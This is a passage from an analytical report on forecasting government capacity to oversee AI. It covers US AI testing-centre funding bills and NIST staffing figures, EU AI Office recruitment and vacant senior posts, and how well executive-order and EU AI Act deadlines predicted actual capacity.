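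In April 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027, the amount the centre was already receiving, and make the duty to establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". The bill also states that nothing in it requires a private company to share data with the centre. Such a statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not give it access to any models.

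The bill that has attracted most attention is Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, introduced in the US House on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

The figure of $100 million a year comes from an amendment that Obernolte offered to his own bill and then withdrew. Roll Call reported that he called the bill's $20 million "insufficient", and that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but wanted to settle the amount later. At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the centre would need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources but named no sum, according to FedScoop. At that point the bill had passed only the committee, and its text still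 had $20 million.

The "$100 million" that a forecaster might have seen in a headline was still several steps from being funded. Obernolte would have to restore the figure, both chambers would have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. Even then, the appropriations committees could provide only $10 million.

Obernolte's bill might matter more for the centre's recruitment than for its funding. NIST has special authority to hire "critical technical experts", and the bill caps how many the centre can have. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too because nobody knew the right number. Lieu's bill would extend the hiring authority from five years to seven. Given the British institute's experience with pay and hiring rules, forecasters should probably watch these clauses at least as closely as the authorised sum.

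### Posts and people

Even when a budget is enacted, some of the posts it funds may stay empty. NIST's submission lists both positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs), which help to show how many do. A position is a post the agency has approval to fill. An FTE is a year of full-time work, so two people who each work half the year count as one.

In fiscal 2025 NIST's main research account had 2,675 positions and 2,218 full-time equivalents (FTE). FTE were 83% of positions, which suggests that about one post in six was empty on average. This ratio only approximates the fill rate, the share of posts with someone working in them.

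The ratio of FTE to posts can be the same for an office that is losing staff and one that is gaining them. If an office with 100 posts starts the fiscal year on 1 October with all of them filled, and 34 people leave halfway through, it records 83 FTE but ends the year with 66 people. If it starts with 66 people and hires 34 halfway through, it also records 83 FTE but ends the year with every post filled. Part-time staff also lower the ratio, even when every post is filled.

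Another reason for caution about the AI programme is that its ratio of FTE to positions matches those of other programmes. It had 67 FTE and 81 positions in 2025, a ratio of 83%. The ratio was also 83% for quantum science, for biotechnology, and for cybersecurity and communications combined. Separate groups rarely lose and recruit staff at such similar rates, so NIST may have applied a common percentage to all of them. If it did, the figures are weak evidence about vacancies in AI.

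The ratio can also improve without any hiring if NIST cuts positions. For 2026, NIST planned 2,450 positions and 2,281 FTE in the main research account, which would raise the ratio to 93%. About three-quarters of that improvement comes from cutting 225 positions, and the rest depends on adding 63 FTE. The 2026 figure is a plan, whereas the 2025 figure is an actual result.

The request for 2027 adds 34 positions but only 25 FTE to the AI programme, because NIST assumed a "lapse" of 25%, meaning that new posts would stay empty for an average of three months while the agency recruited. Of the 34 posts, 29 are technical, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. The salaries are $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade.

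That schedule has already slipped. If Congress provides the money on 11 December and NIST then needs an average of three months to fill each post, the new staff will start in mid-March on average and contribute about 19 FTE in fiscal 2027 instead of 25. If a full budget arrives only in March, as the final 2025 stopgap did, they will contribute about 10.

An agency may also leave part of its appropriation unspent in a given year. Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51 million for 2025, and NIST committed $38.2 million, or 75%, that year. NIST can carry the remainder over, and it planned to commit $70 million in 2026 against a new appropriation of $56 million. Using the 2025 appropriation to measure that year's activity would therefore overestimate it by a third.

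### What an adequate budget would be

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of how much money the centre needs. It puts the annual cost at $26 million for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one. The limited centre could run basic tests on new models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The equipped centre could do everything that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it, including continuous monitoring of foreign AI.

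IFP listed the tasks in the plan and in the commerce secretary's announcement of the renamed centre, then sorted them into four groups. It estimated the staff needed for each group after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 per person, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal costs, for a total of about $351,000 per person.

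Dividing IFP's costs by this amount recovers the staffing it assumed for an equipped centre:

| Work | Cost ($m) | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | 148 |

IFP then added one manager or support worker for every six to ten specialists, and 10% for other overheads. On top of that, it allowed 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These additions raise the $52 million to between $74 million and $79 million, a little short of the published $84 million. The detailed model probably includes staff or costs that the summary leaves out.

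The cost per person looks reasonable. IFP's method comes to about $456,000 for each member of staff, including overheads, contracts and computing. The administration's request works out at $472,000 for each new post, even though NIST assumed lower salaries. The two estimates are not fully independent, because IFP took its multiplier from an earlier NIST budget, but they suggest that the cost of a tester is not the main source of uncertainty.

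The number of testers is a judgement, and IFP gives no range for it. The centre might need 70 people to develop evaluations, or 35. IFP notes that staff could move to other work once the first evaluations exist, which would lower the cost, but that research on hidden backdoors in models could require many more people. The list of tasks is also uncertain, since the Action Plan only recommends them and a later administration could drop half. The method sets computing at a fixed share of staff costs, although the amount needed depends on how many models the centre tests and how thoroughly.

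IFP, which campaigns for a larger centre, calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This comparison is weak because there is no reason for the budget to rise with the size of the government. Testing a model for help with bioweapons costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

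The costing is a helpful yardstick if used cautiously. The president's $27 million would buy roughly the limited centre. IFP notes that the administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would not cover even the limited centre, while his $100 million would cover the equipped one with some room for error.

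### How well each stage predicted the next

The best predictor of the centre's appropriation has been its previous appropriation. This was exactly right for 2025 and, if NIST used the full allowance, for 2026. Those are only two cases, and in one of them Congress simply extended old budgets. But Congress does that when it can't agree, so a forecaster should start from $10 million and change that figure only for a good reason.

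Requests have been worse predictors of appropriations, at least for NIST as a whole. The administration proposed cutting the agency's research and standards work by $150 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress cut the laboratories by $13 million, excluding earmarks. In the 2027 round, the House accepted the proposed laboratory total almost exactly but refused to abolish the manufacturing programme. These cases mostly concern proposed cuts, and Congress may treat a proposed increase for a popular centre differently, so it is not yet clear whether the $27 million request will predict the centre's funding. If the final appropriation is $10 million, the request will count as a false alarm.

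A committee's bill is closer to the final law, though the amounts can still differ substantially. In the 2026 round, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.605 billion for NIST and Congress enacted $1.847 billion, 15% more. Additional earmarks probably explain much of the difference, and Congress kept the Senate's figure for building maintenance. A bill is therefore a better guide to the lines an agency controls than to its total. For the centre, the most important details are the sum in the explanatory statement and whether the wording is "up to" or "no less than".

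Authorisations have not predicted the centre's funding so far. Congress funded the centre for three years without one, and committee approval in 2024 led neither to a law nor to more money. In the scoring table's terms, the approval was a false alarm for funding. A statute could still protect the centre or make hiring easier, even if it brought no extra money.

The executive branch can also raise the centre's budget without any of these signals. IFP points out that NIST's leaders can move money between laboratory programmes, that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and that other agencies can pay the centre for evaluations or lend it staff. The modernisation loan shows that such routes work. They leave few public traces in advance, so a forecaster who has ruled out a larger appropriation should still assign some probability to a larger centre.

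## The EU AI Office's recruitment: posts announced, advertised and filled

Unlike the US centre, the EU AI Office has a law that sets out its duties and an announced target for its size. Its main difficulty has been recruitment. In May 2024 the European Commission announced that the office would employ about 140 people, and two years later it did. The announcement was a weaker signal of capacity than this suggests, because many of the 140 already worked for the Commission and two of the posts that matter most for testing models stayed empty for at least 18 months.

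### How many of the first staff were new

At the start of 2024, the Commission wanted a smaller office of about 100 people, with 20 transferred internally and 80 from elsewhere (Kroet, 2024, *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). By 29 May, four months later, the planned total had risen to 140, but the number still to be recruited was again about 80 (Kroet, 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*).

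The office was a restructured version of an existing Commission AI department, so about 60 of its 140 staff were in place before it opened on 16 June. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head. The 80 recruits were a better indicator of new capacity than the total number of staff.

The larger number was easy to misread. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the office had filled all but two of its positions, which can only have been true of the senior ones.

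The existing staff also had other work, such as supporting robotics research and promoting AI in public services. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, with only around 30 of them implementing the Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*).

That share has since grown. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's July 2026 count of 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. These two units enforce the rules for general-purpose models and now have about half the staff. If Voss was counting roughly the same teams, the two units gained about 42 of the 60 people the office added in those 19 months.

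Published counts of the safety unit differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament in mid-2026 that the unit had over 40 people. Stan reported 36 only two days before the official's figure of 38. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September figure of about 40 from The New York Times. These differences are too small to show a trend, and may reflect a few people leaving and others joining, or different treatment of seconded staff.

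The European Commission's web page gives a total of more than 125, which is probably out of date because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the same figure in autumn 2025.

### How full the office was

As a formula, the fill rate is:

fill rate = people in post ÷ posts approved or advertised × 100

The table applies this formula to all 140 posts announced in May 2024 and to the 80 new ones alone. The number of people in the new posts is the total staff minus the original 60. The May 2025 count comes from Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

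| Date | Staff | Fill rate, all 140 posts | Fill rate, 80 new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60 | 43% | 0% |
| December 2024 | about 85 | 61% | 31% |
| May 2025 | 100 | 71% | 50% |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | 89% | 81% |
| July 2026 | 145 | 104% | 106% |

Counting transferred staff makes the office's recruitment look much further along than it was, especially in the first year. In December 2024 the office had filled three-fifths of all its posts but less than a third of the new ones. These fractions are approximate because the counts are rounded and come from different people.

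The office still had hiring to do despite a fill rate above 100%, because its target had risen. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 staff. By July 2026 it had grown by only about 20, a fill rate of 91% against the higher target.

By some standards, the office has not been slow to hire. It added about 25 people in its first six months, roughly as many as the 22 technical researchers Britain's institute added in its first eight. But Britain's figure excludes lawyers, managers and other support staff, while the office's figure includes everyone.

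Other published numbers cannot be used to calculate a fill rate. Transformer reports that two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, but does not give the number of posts. Voss wanted the two enforcement units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. They had 72 in July 2026, 36% of 200, but Voss's figure was a politician's demand, so this percentage measures disagreement about the right size of the units, not vacancies.

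### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The head of the AI safety unit oversees the evaluation of general-purpose models, and the lead scientific adviser guides how the office evaluates them. Both posts were vacant when the office opened, and Agence Europe's source expected no announcement before the summer.

In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would head the AI Office's safety unit. He did not take the post, which stayed empty until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This was 18 months after the unit opened and four months after the rules it was meant to supervise began to apply. Delescluse had two decades of experience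 in digital policy, which is useful for running an enforcement team but is not evidence of skill in testing models.

The Commission first looked for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser only among EU staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a leading AI scientist already, and warned that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other scientists. The Commission found nobody suitable internally and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

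The public vacancy opened in late 2024 and drew dozens of applications, Kroet reported, but the post was still empty in May 2025 and when Delescluse was chosen that December. The European Commission named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post at the start of August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This was about 20 months after the post was advertised and more than 25 months after the office opened. Abate works on verification, which uses mathematics to check that systems, including those that behave partly at random, stay within set limits (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

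The AI Office filled one of these two posts in December 2025 and the other the following summer. In autumn 2025, when both were still vacant, 89% of posts across the office were filled, so the overall fill rate alone would not have shown that its main technical leaders were missing.

### Why hiring took so long

Pay is the most obvious cause of the AI Office's difficulty recruiting. According to Transformer, recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU staff pay little tax, so the offer is better than it looks, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the pay scales were too rigid to attract people from industry. Britain's AI institute had an allowance that could double a researcher's base salary, and the AI Office had no obvious equivalent.

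Recruits from outside the EU civil service can start at a lower grade than an advertisement may suggest. The European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader in the compliance unit at grades AD5 to AD12. The notice asked for at least five years of legal experience, four of them leading or coordinating a team. Under its annex, an outside recruit would normally start at AD5 unless a recent or planned competition in the field set another grade. The Commission could grant AD6 or AD7, and AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". The top four grades, AD9 to AD12, were therefore open only to existing officials and people who had passed an EU entrance competition.

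Those candidates also had priority, and the Commission could hire an outsider only if none of them was the best fit. It had first published the post internally and to other EU institutions. The Commission searched for a scientific adviser in a similar order and hired nobody at the internal stage.

Recruitment takes several months even without a failed internal search, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The team leader's first contract would last one to three years, with one extension of up to two years. Contract agents, a category of temporary staff the office uses widely in its 2026 calls, start with one year and can stay for at most six. These limits deter people from leaving permanent jobs to move to Brussels, though Britain's institute grew even though its fast-track appointments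 lasted only 24 months.

Nationality requirements further reduce the pool of candidates. The office normally requires EU citizenship, which rules out most British and American specialists, while Britain's institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Transformer also reports pressure to balance hiring across the 27 member states, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Commission encourages applications from under-represented countries but states in its notices that it reserves no posts for them, and Baneth thought the pressure was an implicit political wish, not a rule.

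The office also had little new money. In early 2024 Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked for reassurance that the office would have enough staff, and the Commission replied that the EU's budget plan for 2021–2027 contained no additional financing. The Commission said it would instead move money from the Digital Europe programme, which funds projects such as supercomputers.

The office hired 27 technology specialists fairly early, even though low pay and citizenship rules applied to junior and senior technical recruits alike, so these constraints cannot fully explain why the adviser's post took so much longer to fill. The internal search is probably part of the reason, and the gap between EU and industry pay is also likely to be widest for senior scientists. The headline target of 140 did not reflect either cause.

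### The 38 extra staff

On 31 July 2026, two days before the office's enforcement powers began, the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) described the EU as adding 38 people to the office who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission had proposed these posts but not yet filled them. Soares had reported a day earlier that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which the Parliament and the member states' governments decide together.

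The number seems to date from the previous autumn. In November 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office wanted 53 more staff. Two weeks later the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gave the same estimate in full-time equivalents. The Commission could cover 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to fill.

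The proposal intended these staff for new work. The office would take over supervision of AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. From 2028 it would also run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can try out products under supervision. If the Commission estimated the workload correctly, the 38 recruits and 15 transfers would only just cover these new tasks, without relieving anyone already supervising frontier models.

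The office also began some of its new work before the new staff arrived. On 2 August 2026 it started enforcing transparency rules and bans for the systems it had taken over. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a European Commission call for contract staff, estimated about 40 openings over the course of 2027. These are probably the same 38 posts, rounded, so counting them as staff in August 2026 was at least five months early. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment once the budget was settled.

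### How to read a vacancy notice

The table compares three notices.

| | Team leader | Legal officer | Call for contract staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Compliance | Compliance | Mainly compliance and safety |
| Grade or group | AD5 to AD12 | Function group IV | Function groups III and IV |
| Deadline | 2 June 2025 | 17 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| First contract | 1 to 3 years | 1 year | 1 year |
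| Longest stay | 5 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Openings | 1 | 1 | about 40 |

A post's unit is the most useful detail, because a lawyer in the compliance unit and a model tester in the safety unit add to different parts of oversight capacity. The next most useful is the skills required. The call for contract staff covers specialists in extracting dangerous behaviour from models, in AI security and in the risks of biological and chemical weapons, as well as lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. It doesn't divide the 40 openings among these groups, so they could produce 30 testers or ten.

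Job notices often leave it unclear whether the office is growing. The European Commission (2026) did not say whether the legal officer post it advertised was new or had been vacated. Fixed-term contracts will make growth harder to judge. If the office fills 40 posts with people who can stay for six years at most, it will have to replace an average of nearly seven a year to stay the same size. By the early 2030s, a steady run of advertisements could reflect turnover alone.

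Notices also leave out how many people apply, accept offers or leave. The number of applicants may be of little help, as the dozens of applications for the adviser's post show. An application to the call for contract staff only puts the candidate into a database. The Commission may then invite the candidate to a test or an interview, but neither commits it to making an offer.

Outsiders usually see only total staff numbers, which combine arrivals and departures. The office planned to hire 35 people in late 2025 and by the following July had grown by about 20. It may have hired about 20 people and lost nobody, or hired all 35 and lost about 15. In the second case the problem would be retention rather than recruitment, and would need a different remedy. Transformer reported that at least two of the office's staff moved to Britain's institute in 2025, so turnover probably explains some of the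 gap.

### Whether the office is too small

Some people who want the office to succeed have criticised its size, including Voss and the Swiss-based group Pour Demain. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). If the office fills all 40 openings and nobody leaves, its two enforcement units will have about 112 people.

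After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That matters because a small team of good testers can do more than a large team of generalists. But a majority of the unit's 40 staff could be as few as 21 people, and a background in cybersecurity does not necessarily prepare someone to test a model for help with biological weapons. Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

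The office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of 60 independent scientists supports its work. Christoph doubts that this solves the problem, because few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

How closely the office can watch each company depends on how many it tries to cover. By September 2025, 27 had signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply with the rules. If the safety unit divided its 38 people evenly among them, each company would get one or two. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right. With five such companies, the unit would have seven or eight people for each, enough to scrutinise documents seriously and do some testing, but probably not to test several new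 models thoroughly at once.

### What the postings predicted, and how late

The AI Office's staff passed 140 between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, roughly 16 to 25 months after the May 2024 announcement that the office would grow. In May 2025 the Commission was aiming to reach that number by the end of the year, so it was either on time or up to about six months late. In the scoring table, the announcement is a correct signal for headcount, with a lead time of up to about two years.

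The signals were much less reliable for technical leadership. A forecaster who believed the June 2024 reports would have expected a head of safety to be appointed within weeks and an adviser soon after the summer. The report about Tudorache proved wrong, and the adviser was appointed about 20 months after the post was advertised.

Recruitment was also a poor guide to when the office would act, and the date its legal powers took effect was a far better one. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler notes, and before any of the 38 extra staff could have arrived. Staffing may matter more for the office's next steps, however, because requesting information takes fewer specialists than evaluating models.

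At past rates of growth, the 40 openings in 2027 would take roughly 12 to 18 months to fill. The whole office grew by about 3.3 people a month from May 2024 to July 2026, and the two enforcement units grew by about 2.2 a month from December 2024. If the budget provides the money and recruitment starts in January 2027, the units would reach full strength between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Recruiting from a single large pool of applicants could speed this up, while departures among existing staff would slow it down.

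## Mandates with deadlines: US executive orders, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

Deadlines are an imperfect signal of a government's capacity to oversee AI. The EU AI Office began using its new powers under the AI Act within weeks of getting them, but a year earlier most EU governments had missed another deadline in the same law. In the United States, federal agencies reported meeting more than a hundred AI deadlines, but the government then lost most of the AI experts it had recruited over the same period.

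A mandate is a law or order that obliges companies or public bodies to act. It might require companies to report dangerous incidents, or an agency to write guidance within 90 days. It can also provide money or posts for the work, but many mandates don't. A company's duty begins on the date in the law even if no official has prepared for it, but an agency completes its task only if it has staff with the time and skill. Forecasters should therefore check what a mandate contains before relying on its dates.

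### The record before 2023

In December 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published an audit of three mandates from the first Trump administration: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the researchers examined each requirement separately and searched more than 200 federal agencies for inventories of how each agency used AI and plans setting out its powers to regulate AI.

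Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements in the three mandates. It also found that only 12% of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the required plans.

An outside audit of this kind can understate what agencies have done, because an agency may write a plan and never post it. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) that agencies had not met all the requirements in federal law and guidance. GAO found that the Commerce Department had completed the selected tasks, but that the White House budget office had not yet written guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

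Writing guidance is much easier than testing a frontier model. After missing earlier AI deadlines, agencies did much better on the next set than a forecaster in 2023 had good reason to expect.

### Executive Order 14110 and who checked it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Stanford counted 150 requirements for federal bodies in it, many with deadlines. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) said that agencies had completed on time every action due by then, more than a hundred in all.

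Some of these tasks led to duties for companies. The Commerce Department required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, training plans and large computing clusters. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. The rule was still a proposal that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The order could also speed up hiring, but only Congress could provide new money for it.

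Stanford and GAO each checked some of the tasks independently:

| Check | Tasks examined | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, after 90 days | 21 | public | 11 done, 8 partly done, 2 unverifiable |
| Stanford, after 180 days | 69 | public | 49 confirmed as done |
| GAO, June 2024 | 13 | agency documents and interviews | all 13 done |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covered only requirements that had fallen due and that the White House had called complete. It counted a requirement as done only if the researchers found public evidence beyond the White House fact sheet. A pilot scheme to give researchers computing power passed easily because it had a website and many public announcements. A new working group at the Department of Transportation failed because the researchers found no specific information about it outside the fact sheet.

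This method probably undercounts completed work, because agencies had good reasons not to publish some results, such as assessments of how AI could threaten critical infrastructure. GAO could see internal documents, but it chose management and hiring tasks with clear deliverables, which were probably easier to finish than the average task. The true completion rate was therefore probably between Stanford's 71% and the White House's 100%.

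Some of the finished work may also have been late. All 13 tasks in GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) were due by the end of March 2024. One was a framework for deciding which new technologies to approve first for government cloud systems, and the General Services Administration issued the final version on 27 June. The White House may have counted an earlier draft as meeting the deadline.

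Stanford stopped updating its list in June 2024, four months before the White House made its claim about the whole year. Even if that claim was accurate, it could not help a forecaster tell strong agencies from weak ones. It reported complete success for every agency, and a signal that appears in every case has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.

### Plans without budgets

Under the order, the White House budget office told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for managing AI safely. Stanford checked 35 large agencies in October 2024 and found that 22 had published a plan, or a statement about their use of AI, by the deadline. Another eight did so within a few weeks, bringing the total to 86%, compared with 12% for the plans under the 2019 order. The two figures cover different documents and different groups of agencies, but those differences can't explain all of such a large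 improvement.

Stanford HAI suggested two causes. The 2023 order was clearer than earlier ones about who had to do what, and by when. Congress had held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates after the 2022 audit. A deadline is probably a better signal when someone outside the agency is known to be checking it.

The agencies' budget requests were much weaker than their plans. Of the agencies Stanford examined, 65% did not specifically ask Congress for AI money for fiscal 2025. The rest asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that costed the US centre, estimated that one AI specialist costs about $351,000 a year including overheads, which is more than the average request.

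Stanford found 80 chief AI officers whose names were public, and 89% of them already had another main job, such as chief information officer. Only one agency had recruited its officer from outside government. Agencies could therefore meet the appointment deadline by giving an existing official a second title.

The content of the agencies' plans was a better indicator of capacity than the number filed. Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 28 described obstacles to using AI responsibly, and the most common included shortages of resources and skilled staff.

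### What survived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Another order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

By October 2024 the government had hired over 250 AI specialists through a recruitment drive linked to the order, and it planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit the original group, told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that she estimated only about 10% of them remained by April 2025. Quirarte had resigned after 23 days under the new administration and is not a neutral source, but other former officials also told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed most of the group out.

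Many of the dismissed staff were on probation or had fixed-term contracts, which made them easy to remove, and a forecaster could have known this in advance. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that probation can last up to three years in some agencies. Fixed-term contracts are also common at Britain's institute and the EU AI Office, so the type of contract is worth checking whenever a government announces many hires.

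Hiring has not recovered either. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 listings for full-time posts requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 report, or about 125 a year. The drop is large, though the two categories may differ slightly.

Brookings reports that the Trump administration kept several of the order's other products, including the chief AI officers, the inventories of AI uses and the changes to how agencies buy technology. The inventories grew from about 2,100 uses in 2024 to more than 3,600 in 2025. Agencies also kept filing plans, and FedScoop found roughly 20 after a new deadline of 30 September 2025.

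These surviving measures mostly help the government use AI, which both administrations wanted, and do little to help it examine frontier models. They are also weaker than they look, since more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation at agencies in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agencies were managing the risks.

The US centre is the main exception. The Commerce Department founded it within weeks of the order, and by October 2024 it had begun testing unreleased models under agreements with two developers. It continued under a new name after the change of president, and its annual budget stayed at $10 million.

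The order was therefore a fairly good signal over one year but a poor one over 18 months. In October 2024, a forecaster could point to completed tasks, new staff and a working test centre. By the following April, only the centre clearly still provided oversight capacity. In the scoring table, the hiring drive counts as a correct signal for forecasts that ended in 2024 and as a false alarm for those that ran into 2025.

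The agencies did what the order asked while it was in force, and it ended because of an election, so its end is only limited evidence against the value of deadlines. But forecasters could have allowed for cancellation, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day and the date of the election was known. Suppose a forecaster in October 2024 thought a friendly president and a hostile one equally likely, and expected 80% of the new staff to stay under the first and 10% under the second. The forecast would have been 45%, or about 112 of the 250. That is still too high, but much closer to the actual number than a forecast that assumed people hired on schedule would stay.

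A later president could revoke Trump's own orders just as easily, including Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) lists a testing requirement in that order.

### The deadline that most EU governments missed

An act of parliament or an EU regulation is much harder to revoke than an executive order, so its deadlines should be more reliable. The EU AI Act is a good test of this because it gave 27 governments the same task and deadline, far more cases than the three testing bodies can provide.

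Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one "market surveillance authority" and one "notifying authority", as Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* explains. A market surveillance authority checks whether businesses follow the Act. A notifying authority approves the independent organisations that assess high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Frontier models are mainly the AI Office's responsibility, so these national bodies matter more for the products that companies build on those models.

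A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most governments were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice without putting it into law. Kroet (2025) reported that Germany missed the deadline, so the problem was not limited to small countries with few officials.

Progress afterwards was slow. Shadow AI Watch's *EU AI Act Enforcement* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that in March 2026 the Commission's official list had national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. On 17 June 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both authorities. Another 12 had named one, proposed a law or made an announcement, and the remaining six had named neither.

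A forecaster who gave each country a 90% chance of finishing by then would have expected about 24 to finish. Nine countries finished in the 22 months after the Act entered into force, or about two every five months. At that pace, 11 would have finished by early December 2026. If all 12 partly prepared countries had joined those nine by then, the total would be 21, with the other six still far from finished.

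These counts don't show how many authorities have staff for the work. Governments were supposed to report on that too. In July 2025 the Commission sent them a template for judging whether their authorities had adequate resources, according to *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But governments have a reason to rate their own regulators generously.

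*EU AI Act in Ireland* (Pollock, 2025) reports that Ireland had named 15 authorities by September 2025, including its central bank and its consumer protection agency. Naming them did not require hiring anyone, because a government can designate existing regulators. The new national AI office that would coordinate them was not due until August 2026. For a forecaster, that office's budget and first appointments would be better evidence of capacity than the 15 names.

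The Act's deadlines have also moved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, for which national authorities will do much of the enforcement. The rules would apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026, and to AI inside products such as medical devices by August 2028 at the latest, instead of August 2027. A government that had missed its own deadline could reasonably see the work as less urgent after the proposal.

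The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models nevertheless began on 2 August 2026, as planned, because the law itself granted them on that date and no further decision was needed. Article 70 required 27 governments to choose an authority and, in many cases, to pass a law. A forecaster should treat a deadline that depends on such decisions as a target, while a date on which the law changes automatically is much more reliable.

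### New York's new office

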